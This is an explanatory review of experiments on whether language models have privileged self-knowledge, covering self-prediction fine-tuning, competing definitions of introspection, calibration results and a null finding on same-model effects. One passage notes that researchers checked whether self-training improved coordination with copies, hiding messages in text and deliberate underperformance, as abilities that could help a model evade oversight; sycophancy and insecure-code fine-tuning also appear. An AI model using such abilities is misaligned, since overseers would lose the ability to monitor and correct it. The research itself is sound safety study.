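# Do language models know themselves? Experiments on self-prediction and learned dispositions

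## What is privileged self-knowledge in a language model?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about themselves fluently and in the first person. A user can ask one who made it, how good it is at arithmetic, or whether it would lie under pressure, and get a reply that is sometimes true. Since about 2024, researchers have been running experiments to find out where the true replies come from. A model may have some way of learning about itself that nobody else has, or it may draw on information that any well-read observer could use.

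Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of learning about a system that is available to the system itself but not to an equally informed outsider. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) gives the example of hunger. A person can tell that she is hungry without watching her own behavior, while everyone else has to rely on her face, her words or a physiological measurement. Introspection is, roughly, learning about one's own states from those states. Researchers differ on what else it requires, and much of their disagreement about language models depends on which further requirements they accept.

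### How a model gets from a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the steps in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, and each layer updates every vector with information from the tokens before it. The model then uses the last vector in the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Near the summits of Mount", "Fuji" might get the highest probability and "Everest" a considerably lower one. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token.

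The vectors between input and output are the model's hidden states, or activations. The model computes new ones for each text. Its weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms the vectors, stay the same across conversations.

Training sets a model's weights. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with the outputs they want. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. Afterwards the model has no copy of the examples to draw on, but the changed weights can alter its hidden states and outputs on prompts quite unlike those in the examples.

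Many of the experiments use LoRA adapters, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give the formula in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. A layer normally multiplies its input by a table of weights W with d rows and k columns. The experimenter freezes W and trains two smaller tables, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns). The layer then multiplies its input by W + (α/r)BA, where α is a fixed scaling factor. This requires training r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r is 1, the experimenter trains 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

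Training alone could explain many of a model's true self-descriptions. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". The statement is correct, but the model may produce it only because its developers trained it to. A model with a different architecture, trained on the same sentence, would presumably say the same thing and be wrong. Training text also contains many examples of people describing their own thoughts and feelings, so a model can learn to imitate introspection without having anything to report.

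A model can also describe itself correctly without having seen that description in its training text. If it has learned from a lot of writing about AI assistants, it could say that it would sometimes drop a correct answer when a user pushes back, and be right because assistants in general do that. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, designed their test to account for this possibility. They ask a model how often it would do something, ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and check whether the answer about the model itself better predicts its behavior. Without that comparison, general knowledge of AI assistants could be mistaken for self-knowledge.

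### Two kinds of experiment

In the first kind, a model predicts an answer it has not given. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ask a model questions of this form: suppose you had to complete "Near the summits of Mount"; what would be the second character of your response? If the model would in fact write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They ask for a property of the output (its second character, whether a number is even, whether a choice favors wealth) because a model asked for the output itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and just complete the sentence. The model must also answer immediately, without written reasoning. To score the answer, the experimenters give the same model the bare prompt in a separate conversation and look at its object-level behavior, meaning what it actually outputs. They then fine-tune one model on thousands of such facts about its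 own behavior (the self-trained model) and a different model on the same facts about the first (the cross-trained model). Both predict the first model's behavior on sets of prompts that neither saw in this training. The first model's task is self-prediction and the second's is cross-prediction. If self-prediction is more accurate, the behavioral data that both models were trained on cannot by itself explain the difference.

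The other kind of experiment gives a model a new disposition and asks it to describe the result. Jan Betley and colleagues introduced the design in 2025, and Bozoukov and colleagues reuse it. They fine-tune a model to prefer, say, a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller, certain one. The training examples contain only choices, and Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that no label marks the risky option. Then, with none of the examples in the prompt, the experimenters ask "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" or request a self-rating from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). Other versions train a model to write insecure code, or to steer a conversation until the other party says a particular word. Researchers call the ability to pass such a test behavioral self-awareness. It is a case of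 out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing and using a conclusion implied by scattered training examples that are not in the prompt. Out-of-context reasoning can also involve facts unrelated to the model itself. For example, researchers train a model on the distances between real cities and a place with a code name such as "City 12345", then test whether it can name the place.

### Two definitions of introspection

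Binder and colleagues define introspection by what an outsider fails to match. On their definition, a model M1 accesses a fact by introspection if it meets two conditions:

- M1 reports the fact correctly when asked.
- A stronger language model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report it.

M2 may get the data through fine-tuning or in its prompt. M2 has to be stronger than M1 so that M1 cannot outperform it merely by being more capable.

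"I am GPT-4o" is true if GPT-4o outputs it, but the report is unlikely to be introspective, because the developer has probably included that information in the fine-tuning data or the prompt, and M2 could learn it from the same place. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" is introspective depends on M1's training data. If the data included a lot of negative feedback on M1's multiplication, M2 could reach the same conclusion from that feedback, so the report is probably not introspective. If the data included no such feedback, Binder and colleagues think the report could be introspective.

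M1's report that it is weak at long multiplication can fail this test however M1 arrived at it, because M2 might give the same answer simply because language models have often been weak at long multiplication. A report can also pass when it shouldn't, if M1's training data imply the fact but M2 is poor at working it out. So the result depends on how good M2 is at learning from the data as well as on M1. In the experiments, M2 never gets M1's full training data. It gets examples of M1's behavior instead, which Binder and colleagues assume are roughly as good for this purpose.

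The learned-disposition experiments fit this definition poorly, because an M2 with the full list of M1's gambles could conclude that M1 likes risk. Binder and colleagues distinguish introspection from out-of-context reasoning, in which the training data imply the new fact. A model that correctly calls itself risk-seeking after fine-tuning may therefore have learned something about itself without introspecting in their sense.

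Lindsey finds the definition too weak because it does not exclude a model that learns about itself by reading its own earlier outputs. He also objects that it concerns facts about a model ("in situation X, I would respond in manner Y") rather than its internal states. He would call success at self-prediction "self-modeling" and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. This is partly a disagreement about terminology, but it matters when reading the literature, because the same result can count as evidence for introspection under one author's definition and not under another's.

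Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, define introspection more strictly than Comșa and Shanahan (2025) do in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* Comșa and Shanahan proposed that a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. In Song and colleagues' counterexample, an experimenter takes a sleeping patient's temperature, wakes him, shows him the thermometer and asks whether he has a fever. The patient reads it and answers correctly. His answer is accurate, and his body temperature caused it through the thermometer, so it meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition. But he has not introspected, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer just as well. Song and colleagues think the same is true of a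 model that writes a sentence and then judges from its style whether its own sampling temperature was high.

Under their replacement definition, a process counts as introspection if it yields information about a system's internal states and is more reliable than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The patient fails this test because a bystander can get the same reading with the same effort. A model would pass if it could pick up its temperature setting from its own internal configuration while an outsider needed a probe that used much more computation to find it. The process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. It also doesn't matter who has the faster machine, because the definition compares the amount of computation used.

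The definition limits the outsider's computation because someone with a model's weights and unlimited computing power could learn anything about it. If privileged access meant information that no outsider could ever obtain, no language model would have any. But the limit creates a problem for self-prediction. Anyone who can run a model can find the second character of its answer by giving it the prompt and looking, which takes little computation and is more reliable than asking the model to predict. Read strictly, the definition seems to rule out the experiment's most basic case. Song and colleagues do not appear to read it that way, since they cite *Looking Inward* as having found evidence of privileged self-access. Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, is stricter and grants a model M1 privileged access only if it describes itself better than a second model, M2, with equal resources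 and access to M1's inputs and outputs. She notes that M1 gains nothing by simulating itself and observing the result, because M2 could run the same simulation. Whether self-prediction counts as privileged access can therefore depend entirely on how much a definition lets an outsider do with the model.

### Accuracy, access and the first person

Suppose a fine-tuned model outputs "I prefer risky options". Someone who credits it with self-knowledge could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

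The weakest requirement for self-knowledge is that the report is accurate, which an experimenter can check by offering the model some gambles. Even people sometimes fail to meet it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The passersby chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson allow that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish, but they argue that people generally explain their own behavior using prior theories about what causes what, and that even their correct explanations come from these theories.

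If they are right, a person's account of her own reasons can be accurate even when it rests on nothing that an observer lacks. Accuracy therefore doesn't establish privileged access, which concerns how a report is reached and shows up only in comparison with someone who has to reach it another way. The comparison can favor a model that is often wrong about itself, as long as outsiders with the same information are wrong more often. Coming from the model's hidden states doesn't make a self-report privileged either, because everything a model outputs comes from them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of a model classifying a film review as positive, which involves reading its hidden states but which nobody calls introspection. The paper treats privileged access as necessary for introspection and also requires second-order computation, in which the model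 represents its own states as states and does not merely use them.

The remaining claim is that the report is about the speaker as itself. Grammar cannot establish this, as the experiment by Binder and colleagues shows. They train both the self-trained and the cross-trained model on questions worded "suppose you were asked", but the cross-trained model's answers describe a different model. It therefore learns to answer questions about "you" with facts about something else. The self-trained model learns answers that describe itself, but even if it has a private route to those facts, it might handle them as facts about whichever system the questions concern. It would then lack what philosophers call first-person knowledge. Similarly, a patient who reads an unlabeled chart and learns that its owner is anemic does not yet know that he himself is anemic, even if the chart is his.

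## Do models predict themselves better than other models can?

Binder and colleagues released *Looking Inward* in October 2024 and published a revised version the next year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They tested four models that are now several generations old: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For every model except GPT-3.5, the self-trained version predicted the model's behavior clearly better than the cross-trained models did. But this took thousands of training examples and worked only for short answers, and even then the self-trained version was wrong about half the time.

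### The prediction task

A typical question quotes a prompt, such as a request to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and asks for the second character of the model's response. If the model would respond "Togo", the correct answer is "o". Predicting a property of the response is harder than predicting the response itself. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a summary the researchers posted online for discussion, reports that GPT-3.5 could reproduce its own answers fairly well but struggled to extract a property from them.

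Written reasoning would remove most of that difficulty. Given a list of animals, a model could write "Lion" and then copy the second letter. If it has to answer immediately, it must work out both the animal and the letter in a single pass through its layers.

Some of the properties concern the text of the answer: its first, second or third character or word, or whether it starts with a vowel. For number sequences, the property is whether the next number would be even. For multiple-choice questions, it is whether the answer would be one of two named options, such as A or C. For dilemmas, it is whether the choice would show a certain attitude, such as a preference for wealth.

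The prompts come from twelve datasets, six for training and six for testing:

| Training | Testing |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences to complete | Story sentences to complete |
| Sequences of countries | Sequences of animals |
| Sequences of colors | Sequences of English words |
| Dilemmas about wealth | Dilemmas about short-term gain |
| Dilemmas about power | Dilemmas about self-preservation |
| ARC, a set of science questions | MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam |

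Binder and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts per training task and built about 30,000 training examples in all. A model that has learned to predict which countries and colors it tends to name is then tested on predicting which animals it would name, so it can't pass by remembering particular answers.

The baseline for these results is to always guess the most common answer for that model, dataset and property. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, guessing "even" every time scores 80%, and self-prediction has to beat that. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be poor on this question but good on a question about the first word of a sentence, where the baseline is much lower.

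The OpenAI models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, so they probably couldn't have reached perfect accuracy however much they knew about themselves. The researchers sampled repeatedly to try to account for this variation, but they acknowledge that it limits the highest possible score.

### What training changed

Before training, the models did about as well as the baseline. Afterwards, average accuracy on the six test datasets had risen from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 70B and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. The averages combine properties of very different difficulty:

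| Property | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama 70B before | Llama 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 67.3% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 47.6% |
| Even number | 40.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% | 63.2% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Attitude shown in a dilemma | 78.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
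| Answer among two options | 77.5% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.3% |

The high figures at the bottom are for yes-or-no questions, which random guessing gets right about half the time. Predicting the second character is more impressive, because there are many possible answers and GPT-4o went from 19.0% to 49.8%. When predicting the third word, even the trained GPT-4o did not beat the baseline.

The rise in accuracy after training overstates how much the models learned about themselves. Before the training, they refused to answer about half of the hypothetical questions, sometimes explaining that a language model cannot predict what it would have said. The researchers counted every refusal as a wrong prediction, so some of the improvement must have come from the models learning to answer at all. The refusals don't affect the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models, since both answered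 nearly every question.

### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

For the main comparison, the self-trained and cross-trained models had the same number and mix of training examples. These are the accuracies for Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the test datasets:

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama leads by about 17 points when both models predict Llama. That lead alone could mean that Llama is better at this kind of task, or that the fine-tuning settings happened to suit it. If so, Llama should also lead when both models predict GPT-4o, but it trails by about 13 points. Each model does better only when it is the one being predicted, so a general difference in ability can't explain both results. GPT-4o's poor prediction of Llama is more surprising because GPT-4o was the more capable model overall.

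Self-training slightly changes how a model behaves. The researchers trained the cross-trained model to predict the changed behavior, which they also used for scoring, whereas the self-trained model had learned from its behavior before the change. This should, if anything, have helped the cross-trained model.

GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than a cross-trained model did, and no better on new prompts from the training datasets. The researchers note that it was bad at predicting several of the properties, including the second character, so a more capable model could make up for not being GPT-3.5 by being better at the task.

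The other models may have known more about themselves from the start, for instance from text about them in their original training data. Binder and colleagues tested the models before self-training or cross-training and found that only GPT-4o was slightly above the baseline. They also found that self-training improved accuracy much more than cross-training did. Both findings are evidence against extensive memorized self-knowledge, but the first is hard to interpret because models sometimes refused to answer, and a model that refuses may still have the information. Before training, the predictions of Llama 70B and GPT-4o also matched their own behavior better than that of other models, so these two may have had a small initial advantage. Lindsey cites earlier work by Laine and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 did somewhat well on hypothetical questions about their own outputs.

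Training the cross-trained models on more data did not close the gap. The researchers trained GPT-4o to predict Llama on between 1,000 and 30,000 examples. Accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.2% at 10,000 examples and then stopped rising, while Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy. When GPT-4o was trained to predict GPT-4, its accuracy leveled off at 36.2%, compared with 49.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself.

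Simple rules, such as repeating the last item in a sequence, probably don't explain the self-trained models' advantage. A capable model should be able to learn such a rule from thousands of examples of another model following it, and then the advantage would disappear.

Readers of the online summary pointed out that the cross-trained models might be at a disadvantage because the questions addressed them as "you". In the revised paper, the researchers trained GPT-4o to predict GPT-4 using questions about "another model" instead. Its accuracy rose from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.

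A chart in the revised paper shows how well each model's predictions match the behavior of every other model, and it includes a result that the main text omits. After learning to predict Llama, GPT-4o matched Llama's behavior 32% of the time and its own behavior 42% of the time. After learning to predict GPT-4o, Llama matched GPT-4o's behavior 37% of the time and its own 45% of the time. This training gave neither model any facts about its own behavior. The models seem to have learned the question format from each other's data and then often answered with what they themselves would have done.

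Guo, Ruis and colleagues, in *Introspective Coupling*, found something similar when they trained models to explain the predictions of other, similar models. The explanations were often more faithful to the trained model's own current behavior than to that of the model it was trained to explain. This happened only as long as the explanations in the training data stayed close enough to the trained model's own behavior.

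This result supports the view that a model's own processing feeds into its answers to such questions. But it also means the cross-trained model is a poor stand-in for an equally informed outsider. If GPT-4o keeps answering as itself when asked about Llama, some of its errors come from that habit rather than a lack of information about Llama. More data of the same kind might not correct that habit, which would fit the plateau. An outsider without the habit might therefore close part of the gap. Blandfort and Pawar, who compare self-descriptions with the actual behavior of other models, consider their baseline a stronger control than an imitator trained on limited examples.

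A model might predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. None of these controls addresses that possibility, but *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) examines it in 21 open-source models.

### Predicting probabilities that were not in the training data

The training examples contain only a model's most probable answer, the one it gives at temperature 0, without that answer's probability or the alternatives. Binder and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's predictions also reflect how likely it is to give each answer, a property called calibration.

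Suppose a model has to name an animal. At temperature 1, where the program picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. "Cat" and "bat" both have "a" as their second character, so a perfectly calibrated model that has to predict the second character of its answer should output "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. At temperature 0 the model would always output "cat", so a training example made from this prompt would contain only "a". The example would be the same if the model also output "cat" every time at temperature 1.

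The researchers tested the models on 1,000 prompts that they had not seen in training. For each prompt, they sampled 20 answers and 20 predictions and compared how often each character (or word, or choice) came up in the two sets. They sorted the cases into bins by how often the model actually gave that kind of answer, then measured error as the average gap between behavior and predictions, in percentage points. If the answers in one bin came up 70% of the time in the model's behavior and 50% of the time in its predictions, that bin would contribute a gap of 20 points.

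For the second character of Llama's answers to animal sequences, the error was 23.0 for the untrained model, 21.3 for the cross-trained GPT-4o and 8.7 for the self-trained Llama. Cross-training barely helped, which is what one would expect if the training data contain no information about probabilities. The other properties give a less uniform picture (lower is better):

| Property | GPT-4o untrained | GPT-4o cross-trained | GPT-4o self-trained | Llama untrained | Llama cross-trained | Llama self-trained |
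|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 20.6 | 22.7 | 6.2 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| Second character | 18.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Attitude in a dilemma | 45.6 | 42.4 | 6.9 | 24.8 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
| Among two options | 26.4 | 18.0 | 11.9 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 12.9 |

(The model named at the top of each column is the target. The cross-trained predictor is the other model.)

For GPT-4o, self-training gives the smallest error on every property. For Llama, it gives a large improvement on words and characters and a small one on multiple-choice questions, but on dilemmas the cross-trained model is better calibrated than Llama. The evidence is therefore strong for the text of an answer, but weaker for the kind of attitude we would most like a model to report.

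Binder and colleagues also note that the predictions track the second and third most common answers, which never appeared in training. For Llama's predictions of second characters, the errors on these were 3.5 and 3.4 points, against 12.3 for the most common answer. Rarer answers leave less room for a large error, though, so the smaller errors are less striking than they seem.

One commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* doubted that calibration requires a model to know anything about its probabilities. Suppose a black box outputs random whole numbers. Someone can estimate how often each last digit comes up by running the box many times, without understanding how it works. Similarly, if the fine-tuned model works out an answer to the quoted prompt and then takes its second character, 20 samples will show roughly the right spread even if the model doesn't know its probabilities.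 A harder test would be to ask the model for its three most likely answers and their probabilities in a single reply. The researchers agreed that this would be worth trying but did not expect it to change the strength of the evidence much.

The objection seems right, but the main point still holds. Calibration is evidence that the self-trained model's predictions draw on the same processing that produces its answers, rather than on statistics it picked up during self-training. It isn't evidence that the model represents its own probabilities as such.

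### Predictions after a change in behavior

If a self-trained model had only stored a description of itself, that description should go out of date when its behavior changes. To test this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o again, on 1,000 answers that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts, with no hypothetical questions among them. This also changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts outside the training set, and the researchers asked it for predictions on prompts where its answer had changed.

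The predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. They matched neither about 43% of the time. GPT-4 showed a larger difference, with 33.6% for the new behavior and 12.2% for the old.

The gap was largest for GPT-4o on dilemmas, where 76.0% of predictions matched the new behavior and 24.0% the old one. Chance is 50% here, because the question is yes-or-no and, when the behavior has changed, each prediction must match either the new behavior or the old one. Llama 70B did worse. On average, 30.4% of its predictions matched the new behavior and 19.5% the old, but when asked whether its answer would be among two options, it predicted its old behavior 69.6% of the time.

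Fine-tuning can make a model's answers less varied and therefore easier to predict. To control for this, the researchers chose test prompts for which the answers were about equally varied before and after fine-tuning. The result hardly changed, with predictions matching the new behavior 36.3% of the time and the old behavior 21.3% of the time.

They call this experiment indirect evidence, and it is weaker than the main comparison in one respect, because no second model was tested on predicting the changed GPT-4o. They argue that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would probably change in different ways on unseen prompts, so it would be unlikely to predict the new behavior correctly. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The method is also fragile, because models began to lose the ability to predict themselves when trained on more than 1,000 examples. Early tests suggested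 that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce this problem.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) shows in a simpler setting how training a model on outputs can also change its answers about those outputs. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 500 questions, with randomly generated labels as the first or second word of the response. The model then got better at predicting the labels when asked questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which it had never seen in training. Their explanation is that the model had learned to associate each prompt with its label, and this association also affected its answers to questions about the prompt. An association with particular prompts would not be enough to explain the GPT-4o result, because the test prompts there were new. But in both cases, changing a model's outputs also changed its predictions, without any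 training on the predictions.

### Is the hypothetical question only a rewording?

Several commenters on the online summary proposed a simpler account of all three experiments. Before fine-tuning, a model gets confused by the words "if you were asked". Fine-tuning teaches it to ignore them and treat the question as "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?" The model then works out a country and takes its second letter, much as it might name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". It beats the cross-trained model because it is more likely than any other model to come up with the same country twice.

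The researchers largely accepted that this might be happening. They agreed that the words "if you were asked" may not matter, and they had themselves suggested self-simulation, in which the model internally computes its answer and then reads off a property of it. But they disputed that this makes the result trivial. The name of the 42nd president's mother follows from facts that any capable model could have learned, but no such facts determine which country Llama would add to an arbitrary list, and GPT-4o remained bad at predicting this after thousands of examples. By their definition, the self-trained Llama therefore has access to something that GPT-4o lacks, even if it gets that access through a very simple process.

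Singh and colleagues agree that the experiment meets the requirement of privileged access, because an observer who has only the prompt can't recover the simulated response. But they think it doesn't meet their other requirement, that the model represent its own states as states. A model that computes "Togo" and reads off the "o" has extracted a letter from a country's name, and it can do this without representing "Togo" as its own answer.

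The researchers also note that experiments of this kind show what fine-tuning can induce, not necessarily what a model could do before. They suspect that fine-tuning mostly brings out an existing ability, and they point out that self-prediction stopped improving after a certain amount of data, as one might expect if the examples taught the models how to answer rather than what the answers were. But a shortcut that is quick to learn would produce the same plateau, so this doesn't settle the matter.

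One commenter found the accuracy suspiciously low, arguing that a model with access to its own processing should discover during training that running the quoted prompt internally always gives the right answer, and should then score almost perfectly. The researchers replied that the model has to work out its answer and extract a property from it in a single pass, and that the second step often fails. The difference between GPT-3.5's ability to repeat its answers and its ability to extract properties from them supports this reply, and so does the steep fall in accuracy after the first word of an answer.

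### Where self-prediction fails

After self-training, GPT-4o predicted the first word of its answers 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third word 8.6%. For Llama 70B the figures were 67.3%, 12.2% and 6.1%. Accuracy fell less for characters, from 58.4% for GPT-4o's first character to 38.7% for its third. To predict its third word in a single pass, a model would have to work out the first two without outputting them.

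Questions about long answers were harder still. In early experiments, the researchers asked models to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the number of words in an explanation, or whether a movie review would be positive or negative. Most models failed to beat the baseline. The researchers left these questions out of the main evaluation because a property that no model can predict can't show whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the averages of just under 50% come from relatively easy properties.

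The failure on movie reviews also bears on what should count as self-knowledge. A commenter argued that real self-knowledge should include general facts about oneself, which make it unnecessary to simulate every word. For example, a person who knows that she dislikes violent movies can predict that she would pan a slasher film without composing the review in her head. One of the researchers answered that he was less interested in such facts, because another model could also learn them by observing the same behavior. If he is right, self-prediction has its clearest advantage on details like the second letter of a country's name, and general traits are a poor test of privileged access.

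Self-training also did little for other kinds of self-knowledge. The researchers tested the trained GPT-4o on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. The trained model scored 0.48 overall, compared with 0.47 for the untrained model and 0.49 for a control model that had practiced similar tasks with examples in the prompt. It improved from 0.26 to 0.41 on one component, but that component involves predicting its own tokens, which is nearly the same task as in training.

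The self-trained GPT-4o was right 50.7% of the time on yes-or-no questions about whether its answer to a factual question would be correct, compared with 55% for the control model. Results were no better for detecting whether a user's stated opinion had biased its answer, where the self-trained model scored 51.9% and the control 50%. Another test measured whether the model could predict its own sycophancy, the tendency to adapt answers to what the user seems to believe. The model had to predict whether it would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" The self-trained model scored 54.3% and the control 50%, which the researchers do not count as a significant improvement. Self-training also did not meaningfully improve the model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself, hide messages in text or deliberately underperform on a test. The researchers checked these three abilities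 because they could help a model evade human oversight.

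## Does the advantage reflect self-access or similarity between models?

When Llama 70B predicts its own answers better than GPT-4o does, it may have access to something that GPT-4o lacks. But the advantage could also come from similarity, because different companies trained the two models on different data. A woman can often guess what her sister will order in a restaurant by thinking about what she would order herself. She will do better than a stranger, although she has no access to her sister's mind, and the more alike the sisters are, the better this works. Every model is more like itself than like any other model, so it might be its own best predictor through similarity alone.

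If the advantage comes from similarity between models, a near-copy of Llama should predict Llama almost as well as Llama predicts itself. Binder and colleagues had no near-copy among their predictors, so their results can't rule this out. A same-model effect is an advantage in self-prediction that remains after accounting for similarity.

### A test with near-identical models

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, a March 2025 paper by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, looked for this effect in 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. The models had between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, and the researchers did not fine-tune any of them. They needed open models because most commercial models don't come with access to the probabilities they assign to text.

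Their first experiment uses pairs of sentences, S1 and S2, that differ in grammaticality, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk". They measure a model's preference between S1 and S2 in two ways.

The direct measure compares how probable each sentence is as a string of text:

ΔDirect = log P(S1) − log P(S2)

With natural logarithms, a value of 3 means that the model is about 20 times as likely to produce S1 as S2.

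The prompted measure, ΔMeta, comes from asking the model a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" The model has to answer "1" or "2", and the researchers record the probability of each answer. Since a model may favor whichever sentence comes first, they ask twice, with S1 first in prompt p1 and second in prompt p2, and take the average:

ΔMeta = ½ [(log P("1" | p1) − log P("2" | p1)) + (log P("2" | p2) − log P("1" | p2))]

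If a model can access its own probabilities when asked, its ΔMeta should correlate with its own ΔDirect across sentence pairs more strongly than with another model's ΔDirect. The researchers therefore calculated the correlation between A's ΔMeta and B's ΔDirect for every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself. They measured how similar A and B are by the correlation between the two models' ΔDirect values, which are obtained without prompting.

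Here is an invented example. Model A answers the questions, and we compare its answers with the probabilities of five models:

| Model B | Similarity to A | Correlation, no same-model effect | Correlation, same-model effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Copy of A trained from another random seed | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| A after instruction tuning | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Larger model of the same family | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
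| Model from another company | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In both columns, A's answers correlate best with its own probabilities. In the first, similarity alone explains this, because the correlations lie on a straight line, each equal to 0.3 times the similarity. In the second, A's correlation with its own probabilities is 0.10 higher than the line gives for a similarity of 1.0, and this difference is the same-model effect.

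To look for a jump in the real data, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts the correlation from the similarity score and the relationship between the models (same model, seed variant, base and instruction-tuned versions, same family, or other). The baseline category is "same model". If there is a same-model effect, the coefficients for the other relationships should be negative, because those pairs should have lower correlations than their similarity predicts.

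The seed variants are the most important comparison for this question. Models from different companies differ in so many ways that A's advantage in predicting itself could have many causes. OLMo 2 comes in versions trained on the same data in different orders, set by a random seed. Such a version shares almost everything with A except A's particular weights. If A has special access to itself, it should still predict itself better than it predicts that version.

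### No jump for the same model

The grammar experiment had 1,048 sentence pairs. For the main analysis, the researchers kept the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since a pair that every model gets right can't show how the models differ. The models did well on grammar whether judged by their answers or by their probabilities, but a model's answers often conflicted with its own probabilities. Agreement between the two was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

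The regression showed no same-model effect. More similar models predicted each other better, with a coefficient of 0.10 for similarity. The coefficient for seed variants was 0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients for models of the same family and for unrelated models were both about +0.05, so after accounting for similarity, A's answers matched these models' probabilities slightly better than they matched A's own.

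A second experiment used word prediction, because judging grammar might require unusually sophisticated introspection. The models chose between two endings for a text, such as "base" and "untrained" for "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their". The texts came from Wikipedia, news published after most of the models' training cutoffs, nonsense sentences with roughly normal syntax, and random word sequences, with 1,000 items of each type. Again, no coefficient was significantly negative. An analysis of only the largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more, also found no same-model effect in either experiment.

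The researchers then looked at the OLMo models alone, comparing four versions with 7 billion parameters and four with 13 billion:

| Test | Average correlation with other OLMo models | Difference when A is compared with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, disputed pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | +0.006 |
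| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the differences is statistically significant.

### How much the null result rules out

The regression can miss a straightforward kind of self-access. Suppose A's answers are a noisy copy of its own probabilities. They would then correlate with B's probabilities only to the extent that B's probabilities resemble A's. If the correlation is 0.30 for A itself, it would be 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 for a near-twin with a similarity of 0.9, and proportionally lower for less similar models. These are exactly the numbers in the invented column with no same-model effect. Even a model that reported its probabilities perfectly would produce no jump, because its correlation with each model would equal its similarity to that model. So the missing jump does not, by itself, show that the models lack access to their probabilities.

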